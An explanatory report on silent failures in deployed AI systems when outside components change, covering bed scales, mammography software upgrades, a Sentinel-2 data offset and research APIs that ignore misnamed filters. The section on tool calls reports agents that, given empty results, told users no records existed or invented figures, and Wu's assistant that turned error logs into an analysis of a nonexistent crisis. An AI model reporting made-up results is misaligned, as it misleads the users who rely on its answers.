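# Silent failures in deployed AI when outside components change

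## What does a deployed AI depend on, and why can a change go unnoticed?

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as scoring patients in a hospital or screening payments at a bank. Besides the model, it needs measurements, documents, other programs and machines to run on. Other organisations own much of this and change it for their own reasons. Sometimes a change stops the AI system with an error message, but sometimes the system keeps running and produces wrong results that look like any others.

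In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system that scores each patient's risk of pressure sores. Low body weight raises the score, and the weight comes from scales built into the beds. The bed manufacturer installs a software update that makes the scales report pounds instead of kilograms. A frail patient who weighs 45 kilograms now appears in the data as 99. Many adults weigh 99 kilograms, so the system accepts the number and returns a risk of 0.12 instead of 0.31. The hospital has set its decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a patient, at 0.25. The ward's screen shows neither a flag nor an error.

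The bed scale is a dependency, which is anything a deployed AI system relies on that someone else controls and can change. The scale's manufacturer is the supplier, meaning whoever makes or runs a dependency. The company that built the scoring system and put it on the market is the developer (the EU's AI Act uses the word "provider"), and the hospital that uses the system is the deployer. The score of 0.12 is a silent failure, meaning wrong output that arrives in a valid form with no error or alarm. If the developer retested the model on stored records, which are all in kilograms, they would find it as accurate as before.

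### Kinds of dependency

Most dependencies belong to one of five kinds, including APIs and hosted models. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands one program uses to request something from another. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the deployer sends it text or images over the internet.

| Kind | A typical change | Who can make it | Does the deployer usually hear of it? |
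|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and their software | An update alters how a scanner sharpens its images | The manufacturer, a service contractor | Often, but the notice goes to whoever maintains the device |
| Tool APIs | A search service ranks its results differently | The API's operator | Usually, if old requests would fail; otherwise often not |
| Hosted models and the machines that serve them | A model name starts to point to a newer model | The model host, or the cloud company behind it | Usually for releases and removals; seldom for changes to the machines |
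| Retrieved documents and data feeds | An editor rewrites a guideline; a vendor redefines a column | Authors, editors, data vendors, other teams | Seldom; the owner may not know that an AI system uses the material |
| Physical and online surroundings | A road crew repaints lanes; a shop redesigns its website | Road authorities, network operators, website owners | Hardly ever directly |

The last column describes ordinary practice, and a contract can bind a supplier to more.

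Changes to hosted models are the easiest kind to check, because hosting companies publish how they handle them. They announce removals early. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove three image models on 1 December. A removal is also easy to notice when it happens. At Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 error, the web's standard response when something cannot be found. A replacement is harder to notice, because programs that use the model keep getting answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to the model offered as "chat-latest" between late June and late November 2026. The company warns that it will keep updating this model and recommends others for live services.

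### Three conditions for silence

A change goes unnoticed when the altered input still has a valid format, the correct answer is unknown or arrives late, and nobody announces the change.

Ordinary software rejects input it cannot process. If the beds had begun to send the word "ninety-nine", or nothing at all, the scoring program would probably have stopped or logged an error. Silent failures come from input that the program still accepts. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) lists as a common case a change in the layout of incoming data that silently breaks the step computing a model's inputs. The essay draws on professional experience and gives no counts.

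Language models make this condition easier to meet, because they accept any text. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a case from a personal assistant that Wu built on such models and runs continuously. A malformed character in some scraped web content made a request fail, and a logging mistake then stored the error messages where the next step expected notes. The language model at that step had instructions to find themes across the notes. It wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that distributes AI models), which the assistant sent to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". A conventional program would most likely have failed on a page of error messages, so a language model accepts a much wider range of broken inputs as valid than the bed-scale system does.

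The second condition concerns ground truth, the correct answer needed to check an output. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on practitioners' views gathered through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It lists missing ground truth among the barriers to monitoring, and quotes earlier research in which such answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Pressure sores, for example, take time to develop. A nurse who turns the frail patient for some other reason may also prevent the sore, and the record will then show a low score and no sore, as it would if the prediction had been correct. Banks have a similar difficulty with loans. A default may come years after the decision, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have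 repaid.

The bed manufacturer may well have published a change notice, but the notice helps only if it reaches someone who knows that an AI system uses the beds' weight readings. The technician who looks after the beds may not know this. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers, hosts and providers each have "only partial information", and their workshop participants complained about the effort of keeping up with vendors' rapid releases.

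A supplier can also be unaware of a change in its own product. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later it reported that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the models' understanding of images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The report does not give the date the company found the bug. Even a candid supplier will leave some gaps in its announcements, because it cannot announce a change it has not noticed.

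### Changes of form and changes of meaning

In the hospital, the number's meaning changed but its form stayed the same, and software checks examine form. A developer can define a valid record (a field named "weight", containing a number between 30 and 250) and reject everything else. This check catches a renamed field, a missing value or a word in place of a number. It cannot catch a weight of 99 sent in pounds, because 99 satisfies every rule. Statistics over many patients might reveal the change, but that requires a different kind of monitoring.

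Suppliers promise less about the content of a model's answers than about keeping existing programs working. OpenAI, for example, commits to avoiding breaking changes within a major version of its API whenever reasonably possible. A breaking change usually means one that makes existing programs fail. Customers should still expect a model's behaviour to change between snapshots, which are successive versions of the model. OpenAI advises them to run their own tests and to use pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one named version so that it should not change unless they choose to change it.

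OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, does not let users pin its API to a dated version. It ships non-breaking changes, including new response fields and status codes, without prior notice, and logs changes to its specification in a public changelog. By this definition, the bed manufacturer's update was also non-breaking. OpenRouter advises programmers to ignore any response field they do not recognise. This is sound advice because it keeps programs from crashing over minor changes, but it also discards a possible sign that something has changed.

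In the opposite case, called interface drift, a supplier renames a tool or rewords its description without changing what the tool does. A conventional program fails as soon as the name changes. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, picks its tools by their names and descriptions, so it may pick a different tool instead of failing.

### Where the idea comes from

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes "unstable data dependencies", which are input signals whose behaviour changes over time. The change can be implicit, when the signal comes from another model that updates itself or from a table that someone recomputes from new data. It can also be explicit, when one team owns the signal and another owns the model that uses it, so the first team may update the signal at any time.

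Their example shows how an improvement can do harm. Suppose a signal runs 10% too high, so that a true value of 100 arrives as 110. A model trained on that signal learns to compensate, in effect multiplying by about 0.91. When the signal's owner corrects the error, the value arrives as 100, but the model still multiplies it by 0.91, so its predictions become wrong. The deployer therefore needs to know whether anything changed, even if the supplier considers the change an improvement. OpenAI's advice to rerun evaluations after its image fix fits this reasoning, since the fix was an improvement.

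Sculley and colleagues also explained why warnings often fail to reach the users of a model's output. Other systems, which they called "undeclared consumers", may read the output from files or logs without the producer's knowledge, so the producer cannot warn them. Compilers can list the code that a program depends on, but comparable tools for data were far less common. They proposed an early form of pinning, in which a team keeps using a frozen copy of the signal until someone has vetted the new one. They acknowledged that the frozen copy goes stale and that somebody has to maintain several versions.

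They also observe that machine-learning systems tend to pass around bare numbers, with nothing to show what each number stands for. If the bed scales sent "99 lb" instead of "99", a change of unit would show in the format of the data, and a simple check could catch it by comparing the unit with the expected one. This works only for meanings somebody thought to write down. It would miss a scanner that sharpens its images a little more than it did last week, because no unit records the sharpening.

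All of this rests on the authors' experience of running such systems. They did not count how often unstable inputs caused harm, and their examples mostly concern signals that one engineering team produces and another consumes. When the supplier is a separate company, the consuming team can't just ask a colleague in person.

### Dated changes and gradual drift

A dependency change happens when an identifiable party does something on a particular date. Drift is a gradual change in the population or the world that no such party causes, as when patients get older or fraudsters learn new tricks. Sculley and colleagues also dealt with drift, describing the external world as "rarely stable", and suggested comparing the distribution of a model's predictions with the distribution of actual outcomes. Either drift or a dependency change can cause a mismatch, so the comparison can show that something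 went wrong but not what. It also requires the actual outcomes, which may not be known for months.

A component update and drift leave different traces in the data. After the bed update, the average weight on the ward more than doubles overnight. An investigator can check that date against the manufacturer's release history, run the same inputs through the old and new versions, and go back to the old one if the supplier still offers it. Drift changes the data gradually, so the investigator has to choose two periods to compare and decide how much difference is too much, and cannot restore the earlier population.

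Retraining a model on recent data, the usual response to drift, can worsen the problems caused by a change in a dependency. A model retrained after a faulty update learns to compensate for the fault, so it will go wrong again when the supplier fixes that fault.

Responsibility also differs. When a dependency changes, one can ask who changed it, whether they knew that AI systems relied on it, and whom they told. Nobody can give notice of an ageing population, so the developer and the deployer are responsible for monitoring that kind of change.

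The distinction between individual changes and drift is not always sharp. If two hundred editors each revise a few pages of a document collection over a year, every edit has a date and an author, but their combined effect on the AI system looks like drift.

### Two taxonomies from 2026

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a formal account of silent failure. A measurement is blind to a failure if its values during the failure are indistinguishable from those of a healthy system and no other signal reveals the difference. The blindness is incidental when the available signals would expose the failure but nobody has set up the monitor, and structural when no use of those signals could expose it. The bed scales are an incidental case, since a running average of patients' weights would have revealed the update.

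Bajaj sorts failures into six classes by the part of the system where they arise, and applies the classes to 36 public incidents and 14 composites built from anonymised company cases. Changes in dependencies appear as sub-types in three of the six, not as a class of their own.

| Class | Where dependency changes appear | Public incidents | Of which silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | The host updates a model without notice | 4 | 2 |
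| Infrastructure | A supplier makes a breaking change to an API | 4 | 0 |
| Integration | The system retrieves from an out-of-date index | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | – | 5 | 5 |
| Safety and compliance | – | 13 | 8 |
| Operational | – | 0 | – |

In the paper's main result, 19 of the 36 public incidents, or 53%, were silent. This is weak evidence about dependencies because the collection includes incidents that no outside change caused, such as a lawyer filing invented citations from ChatGPT and the British Post Office's faulty accounting system. The five evaluation failures also count as silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer classified 20 of them and agreed every time, but was given only the definitions of the six classes, so the agreement does not support the labels "silent" and "not silent". The abstract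 also describes operational failures as 100% silent, while the body says this only of evaluation failures.

The larger problem for this report is that the class called model drift combines a host's unannounced updates with gradual shifts in what users send. It therefore mixes changes that a known company made on a specific date with changes that nobody made. The infrastructure row fits the distinction between form and meaning fairly well, since failures there tend to raise errors, but it contains only four incidents.

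Wu instead sorts errors by how they escaped notice. The 22 incidents come from that one personal assistant over eight weeks in 2026, and they went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. For nearly every incident, Wu identifies a trigger that sets it off, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. Outside parties mostly supply triggers, such as the malformed character in the scraped web page. The amplifiers and concealers belong to the system's owner, and Wu argues that they are the better place for repairs because new triggers will always come from outside.

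The longest silent failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk failed because the Mac's operating system denied scheduled programs access to the disk. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the assistant's software logged as normal. No supplier had changed anything; the owner did not know that the operating system restricted access by default. Several of Wu's other incidents also involved no change by a supplier, so the 22 incidents are not a count of dependency changes. They also exclude any failure that was still undetected when Wu stopped collecting incidents.

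## What happens when a sensor or its software is updated?

The best-documented case comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland, where a software upgrade on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women whom an unchanged AI system would have called back for further tests. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) came across the effect while testing whether the system, a commercial product, would work at a new site, and reported it in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*.

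### The upgrade in Grampian

In UK breast screening, two readers look at each woman's X-rays (mammograms) and a third settles disagreements. If the images look suspicious, the service recalls the woman for further tests. De Vries and colleagues ran an AI system called Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored images from 55,916 examinations that NHS Grampian had carried out between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and recommends a recall if the score reaches a decision threshold. The results did not affect any woman's care. Because the images were old, the researchers knew which women had turned out to have cancer. Screening had found 450 cancers, and doctors had diagnosed another 156 between screening rounds (interval cancers).

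All five X-ray machines were the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the researchers initially knew of no differences between them. But Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines. The image headers, which hold technical data about each image, showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. One machine received the upgrade around September 2016 and three between February and May 2019. The fifth, a mobile unit, did not receive it during the study.

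| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate, threshold fixed at 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| Cancers the first reader flagged | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Cancer-free women the first reader cleared | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Both ends of Mia's range rose by a factor of about 2.9. The evidence that the upgrade caused this is good for an observational study. The same version of Mia read every image, the human readers' results stayed almost the same, and a change in which women attended is unlikely to have coincided with the upgrade date of each machine.

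It is less clear what changed in the images. De Vries and colleagues write only that the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect image characteristics. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that it changed the sharpness of the images in a way that the human eye could hardly see. The two sources also disagree on which release was responsible. The audit identifies it as version 1.10.0.412, which does not match the version numbers that de Vries and colleagues report.

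### A threshold that was already wrong

The same study reports a second, larger change in recall rates, which is easy to mistake for the first. Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, 0.1117. After Kheiron recalculated the threshold from local images, the figure fell to 13.0%. The service had recalled 5.0% of all the women it screened.

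The upgrade did not cause most of that fall. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 examinations, or 18%, took place after a machine's upgrade. Across all 55,916, the preset threshold gave a recall rate of 47.7%. Even if Mia recalled every woman examined after an upgrade, it must have recalled at least 36% of those examined before one. The preset threshold was therefore far too low for these machines under the old software too. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from Hologic and three other manufacturers, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

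The upgrade's own effect is visible only when the threshold stays the same, as it does in the table, at 0.2938. That was Kheiron's first attempt at a threshold for the site. After the jumps were discovered, Kheiron replaced it with two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. It chose each to make sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of cancer-free women not flagged) as nearly equal as possible.

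De Vries and colleagues then applied the two thresholds to 45,444 examinations not used in the calibration. Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, or 91.4%, while the first human reader had flagged 261. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, or 34.1%, all of which the normal process had missed. The preset threshold would have caught 298 of the 303, so recalibration missed 21 more cancers but avoided about 16,000 recalls. The recall rate after recalibration was 13.0%, still above the 9% that UK screening standards accept, and the researchers concluded that Mia would work best combined with human readers.

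It is uncertain whether the higher threshold fully repaired the damage. The machine upgraded in 2016 ran the new software for most of the study, so it gives the best evidence of how that threshold performed. Its recall rate of 12.9% was in line with the other machines. Mia caught 26 of the 31 cancers imaged on it, or 83.9%, compared with 90.5% to 93.6% on the three machines upgraded later. But with so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the 2016 machine runs from 66.3% to 94.5%.

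The study covers one product at one centre. Two of its authors worked for Kheiron, which also calculated the thresholds, but academic researchers evaluated the results in a secure system the company could not access.

### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

A mammography machine records a raw image, and its software then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye. AI systems normally work on this processed version because, as Mackenzie and colleagues explain, clinics rarely keep the raw one for long. The AI system converts the processed image into a score, which is then compared with the threshold. An update to the processing changes the pixel values and so can change the scores, but the threshold remains the one set using images from the old software.

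If S is the score and t is the threshold, the share of women flagged is P(S ≥ t), the probability that a score reaches the threshold. If an update adds a constant d to every score, the share becomes P(S + d ≥ t), which equals P(S ≥ t − d). The update therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by d on the old images. Kheiron's two thresholds for Grampian differ by 0.16. If the upgrade had raised every score by that amount, keeping the old threshold of 0.27 would have been like lowering it to 0.11. Real updates are unlikely to move every score equally, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the shift.

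Screening found cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women in Grampian, so when such a shift pushes more women over the threshold, nearly all of them are healthy.

The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, cannot detect this failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC stays the same however many extra women the system recalls. Mia's AUC in Grampian was 0.95, which is very good, even though its preset threshold recalled nearly half the women based on the same images.

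A clinic cannot rely on its radiologists to notice that images have become harder for an AI system to read. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compares AI models with radiologists on 28,278 mammograms from a US health system. When the X-ray exposure rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the specificity of a combination of leading AI models fell by 4.5%, with no significant effect on the radiologists. Pressing the breast harder slightly lowered the radiologists' specificity and had no significant effect on the AI.

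### One threshold on three machines

The scores went up in Grampian, and in live use somebody would probably have noticed the extra recalls. If scores go down instead, the AI system flags fewer women, the workload gets lighter, and the missed cancers may not appear for a year or more.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) show how large a downward difference can be. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that gives a score from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from six sites of a Swiss screening programme. The threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 23 for all the images together. They then calculated the best threshold for each of the three machine models separately.

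| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Women with cancer | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at 23 (95% confidence interval) | 90.5% (81.5 to 96.1) | 65.7% (47.8 to 80.9) | 90.5% (69.6 to 98.8) |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
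| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold (95% confidence interval) | 87.8% (78.2 to 94.3) | 77.1% (59.9 to 89.6) | 90.5% (69.6 to 98.8) |

At the shared threshold, the system missed about one in ten cancers on Siemens machines and one in three on Philips machines. The intervals are wide because the Philips figure is based on 35 women, but the Siemens and Philips intervals do not quite overlap. Differences between the women probably do not explain the lower Philips scores. After adjusting for age, breast density and several other factors, Blum and colleagues still found an average score of 6.4 on Philips machines, compared with 16.6 on Siemens and 15.8 on GE.

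These figures compare different women on different machines, so they do not show what happens when a clinic swaps one machine for another. One of the six sites changed its machine during the study, but the analysis groups images by model and does not follow that site through the change. Suppose that the differences come entirely from the machines. If a clinic replaced a Siemens with a Philips and kept the same threshold, the system would flag 50 of every 1,000 women instead of 235, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement.

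A new threshold would only partly help that clinic. Lowering it to 16 raised sensitivity on the Philips machines to 77.1%, still well below the other two, and even this figure may be too high because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images. When all scores shift by the same amount, moving the threshold by that amount restores the old results. On the Philips images, however, the scores for cancers and healthy breasts had moved closer together, which no threshold can correct. The cancers found at screening had a median score of 28, against 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE.

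Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at iCAD, its developer, told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. The researchers say there may be other causes, such as image quality. iCAD had licensed the system for all three models, and the screening programme did not know beforehand that the scores would differ so much.

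### How many versions are in use

Each software version may need its own threshold, so the number of versions in use matters. Mackenzie and colleagues collected header data for 498 mammography systems in the UK between January 2023 and February 2024, from 28 of the 35 medical physics departments they approached. The data covered seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its main software. The 126 Selenia Dimensions systems ran seven versions.

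The software version also doesn't fully determine how an image looks. The 43 Siemens Inspiration systems had six software versions but ten different image-processing settings. One screening unit had settings named after it that matched no other Siemens system in the audit. The radiation dose, which affects image noise, ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard level on Siemens machines.

One department's records went back further, covering 26 Hologic systems from 2011 to 2024. In any given year, between two and six software versions were in use across these systems. One version stayed in use for ten years, others for only one or two. In Grampian, one machine ran the new software for more than two years before the next one received it. An AI developer therefore can't assume that a clinic's machines all change together.

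Release notes are of limited help. Mackenzie and colleagues report that most manufacturers produce some notes, but these are "not always comprehensive". Using Hologic's notes and a Dutch evaluation programme, they listed past changes, including a higher dose for small breasts, a less prominent white skin line and different brightness around implants. Such notes describe how images will look to a radiologist, but a clinic can't learn from them how much an AI system's scores will change. The image headers record the processing settings, but often as a string of letters and numbers without a key.

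The audit did not run any AI system, so it shows how much the machines vary but not how much harm this variation causes. Direct tests of updates are scarce. *The impact of updated imaging software* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025), a study of a type of ultrasound imaging, still described the effect of such updates on AI models as "unclear".

Mackenzie and colleagues also warn that a clinic sometimes cannot reverse an update after finding that it has made the AI system worse. The clinic must then recalibrate the system or stop using it. Recalibration takes time because it requires images from the new software, including images of cancers. Kheiron used 97 examinations with cancer to set its post-upgrade threshold in Grampian, and the researchers had to supply 35 of them specially because there were so few. At 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a service the size of Grampian's would need about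 eight months to gather 97.

### A faster recalibration in London

A clinic can adjust a threshold much sooner if it looks only at how many women the AI system recalls. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with a Google system at 12 NHS screening sites in London. From November 2023 to February 2024, the system read 9,266 examinations without influencing anyone's care. The researchers had set its thresholds using images from around 2016.

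After about two weeks, the system's recall rates were 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers' rates were 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues wanted the system to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, so they made the thresholds stricter. Over the following weeks, the system's recall rate was 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both. This met the target at the first service, but at the second the system's rate was still more than five points above the readers' rate.

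The system's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it ranked the women as well as before, and the main problem was the thresholds. The recall rate alone could not have shown this. If an update had made the scores for cancers and healthy breasts more similar, as on the Philips machines in Switzerland, the researchers could still have adjusted the thresholds to bring the recall rate down to the target, but the system would have missed more cancers.

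As far as the researchers could tell, no software update caused this shift. They point first to newer machines. In their older data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. Kheiron's unrelated AI system recalled too many women on the Selenia Dimensions as well. Its preset threshold also came from machines that included the Lorad Selenia, and was far too low for the newer model.

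Kelly and colleagues also mention changes in the women attending and in the behaviour of the human readers, who had become more selective. The readers' behaviour widened the gap that the researchers were trying to close between the readers and the AI system, but it cannot have changed the system's scores. The researchers do not estimate how much each cause contributed. Because the old and new images are eight years apart, the effects of replacing the machines are mixed with those of ordinary drift.

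### An offset in satellite images

The same thing can happen with any sensor whose supplier processes the data. The two Sentinel-2 satellites of the European Space Agency (ESA) photograph the Earth's land surface every five days, and many research groups use the images to train models that map crops, forests or floods. Each pixel arrives as a whole number. Before 2022, users divided this number by 10,000 to get reflectance, the share of sunlight that the ground reflects.

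On 25 January 2022, ESA began adding 1,000 to the numbers it uses to store reflectance. This preserved the slightly negative reflectances that atmospheric correction can produce over dark surfaces, which the old format had cut off at zero. The correct formula for reflectance became (number − 1,000) / 10,000, and ESA recorded the offset in a new metadata field. A program that ignored this field still received valid numbers, but it calculated every reflectance 0.1 too high.

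Leaving the offset in can lower the vegetation index NDVI, a standard measure of plant growth. NDVI is the near-infrared reflectance minus the red reflectance, divided by their sum. For dense vegetation with reflectances of 0.30 and 0.03, it is 0.27 / 0.33, or 0.82. With the offset left in, the reflectances appear as 0.40 and 0.13, and the index falls to 0.27 / 0.53, or 0.51, a believable value for thinner vegetation. In *NDVI values are low after Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes in Jan 2022* (2024), a discussion on the forum of the satellite company Planet, a user asked in April 2024 why the index had been low since January 2022. A reply named ESA's change, made more than two years earlier, as the probable cause.

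Before the change, *Sentinel-2 product upgrade*, from the regional data service Copernicus Australasia, warned users of a "high risk" of effects on their processing and products. Some companies that distribute the images also handled the change for their customers. Sentinel Hub's *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat* called the new numbers a breaking change but said that most users would hardly notice, because the company would convert them to reflectance itself. This protects customers only while they stay with the service. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, warns that distributors process the same images differently, so a team that trains a model on one distributor's images and runs it on another's may introduce a similar error.

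The vegetation index is a fixed formula, and a trained model might react more or less strongly. *PRUE* (Muhawenayo, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It tested models that outline farm fields, using images prepared differently from the training images, such as by leaving the offset in or dividing by a different number. It measured accuracy as intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true fields overlap divided by the area that either covers. An existing model scored 0.68 with correctly prepared images, and its score changed by 0.05 on average with the others. This confirms that such changes affect models, but the average covers several kinds of change, so the effect of the offset alone could be larger or smaller.

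Muhawenayo and colleagues also built a model that barely reacted to these changes. During training, they randomly varied the brightness and scale of the images so the model learned not to depend on exact values. This alone reduced the average change from 0.05 to 0.03. Combining it with a larger network and other training adjustments reduced the change to 0.00 and raised accuracy to 0.76. The method suits changes that a developer can anticipate, and brightness shifts are among the easier ones.

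The offset also ended up in training data. *EO-VAE* (2026) describes an inspection of TerraMesh, a large public collection of satellite images whose makers say in its documentation that they removed the offset. The pixel values still fell into two distinct groups, one from before January 2022 and one from after. According to nilsleh, in *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh*, TerraMind was trained on this collection. TerraMind is a general-purpose model that other teams adapt for their own tasks, so those teams may have inherited the inconsistency without handling the original images.

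## What happens when a tool an AI agent calls changes or stops doing what it is asked?

An AI agent requests most of its information from tools, whereas an AI system that reads mammograms is given the images. A mismatch between an agent and a tool can therefore arise in the request as well as in the reply.

### How an agent calls a tool

Suppose a researcher asks an agent how many tumour samples in a catalogue passed quality control. The harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, gives the model a list of available tools. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of its parameters. The model picks a tool and writes a call for a count of samples where the type is "tumour" and the quality is "pass". The harness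 sends the call to the tool's server, the program that carries it out, and returns the reply to the model. If the reply is 120, the agent will most likely tell the researcher 120. It has not seen the catalogue, so it cannot tell whether 120 is the count it requested or a different one.

A supplier can disrupt an agent's use of a tool by rewording the tool's description or renaming a parameter, which is interface drift if the tool still does the same thing. It can also change the program on the server without changing the description.

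The model may also be working from an old description. MCP's draft specification recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require that servers announce a changed tool list. The announcement of the protocol's July revision says that a harness may reuse its copy of the list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool may also change after the model writes a call but before the call runs, for example while a person decides whether to approve it.

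### Wrong counts from research databases

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested how 15 public research APIs respond to slightly wrong requests. Each API received a search without a filter, the same search with the documented filter, and two or three versions in which the filter had a plausible but wrong name. For example, the correct way to limit a search to humans in the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) is to put "human[orgn]" in the search term. A wrong version used "organism=human" instead.

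Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter. They returned the count for the unfiltered search, along with status 200, the web's standard code for success. The other five returned an error. These are some of the ten:

| Database | Contents | Count with a misnamed filter | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | Drug-like molecules | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
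| UniProtKB | Proteins | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI Gene | Genes | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| Zenodo | Research files | 110,913 | 25,549 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist | Wildlife sightings | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

A chemist might question a count of 2.9 million molecules, but hardly anyone would question 18,185 wildlife sightings.

Dip and colleagues also requested more records per page than each API allows, and six of the 14 APIs they could test sent fewer records without an error. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. Of the 15 APIs, 11 answered at least one plausible mistake with a success code and a wrong result. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected misnamed filters but is among the 11 because it cut oversized pages short.

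None of these APIs had changed, but an agent makes the same kind of mistake if it keeps using a filter's old name after the supplier renames it. In another experiment, which comes close to that situation, they gave agents documentation for nine of the APIs, either correct or with one filter name wrong. These agents ran on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agents answered 92.1% of the questions correctly with correct documentation, but reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time when one name was wrong.

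### Rules that software cannot read

Whether a bad request produces a visible error depends largely on how the supplier has written down its rules. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial people-search service that uses the code "vp" for vice presidents. A search with that code found 28,417 people at companies of a certain size. The same search with "vice_president" found none and returned no error. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service dropped the filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

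Across 27 suppliers, requests that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error in all 111 cases, while requests that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently in 44 of 61. Li and colleagues sent their requests through Monid, an intermediary with which they are affiliated, and Monid's software raised 110 of the 111 errors after comparing the requests with the schemas. The errors are therefore weak evidence of how the suppliers behave, but they do confirm that software can enforce machine-readable rules. In 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of parameters had such a rule. If a supplier replaced "vp" with another code and announced the change only in prose, no automatic check would reject requests that used the old code.

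Agents handled these failures badly. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on ordinary search tasks, and 94 of the runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of those, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Agents tried another value in 11 of the runs but never found one that worked. For one parameter, the researchers fixed the problem by listing the accepted values in the schema. All 88 attempts had failed when the parameter's description gave only one example of an accepted value, and none of 89 failed after the change.

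### Checking a count with more counts

A reply of 120 gives no sign that the API ignored a filter. Dip and colleagues detect the error by sending the same API further queries whose answers must agree with the first. If N is the number of records the API reports, then for any two conditions A and B

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

The count identity is the rule that the tumour samples that passed quality control and those that did not must add up to all the tumour samples.

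If the catalogue holds 120 tumour samples and 90 passed the quality filter, a working API returns 90 for samples that passed, 30 for those that did not and 120 for the total. An API that ignores the filter returns 120 for all three queries. The first two counts should add up to the third, but 120 + 120 = 240, so at least one count must be wrong. The harness runs this test for each condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition.

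The identity can also hold when the count is wrong. If ten of the 30 remaining samples have the status "pass-provisional" and the API counts every status beginning with "pass", it reports 100 passes and 20 others. These add up to 120, but the correct number of passes is 90. The identity can also fail when the API has filtered correctly, because samples with no quality status may appear in neither group.

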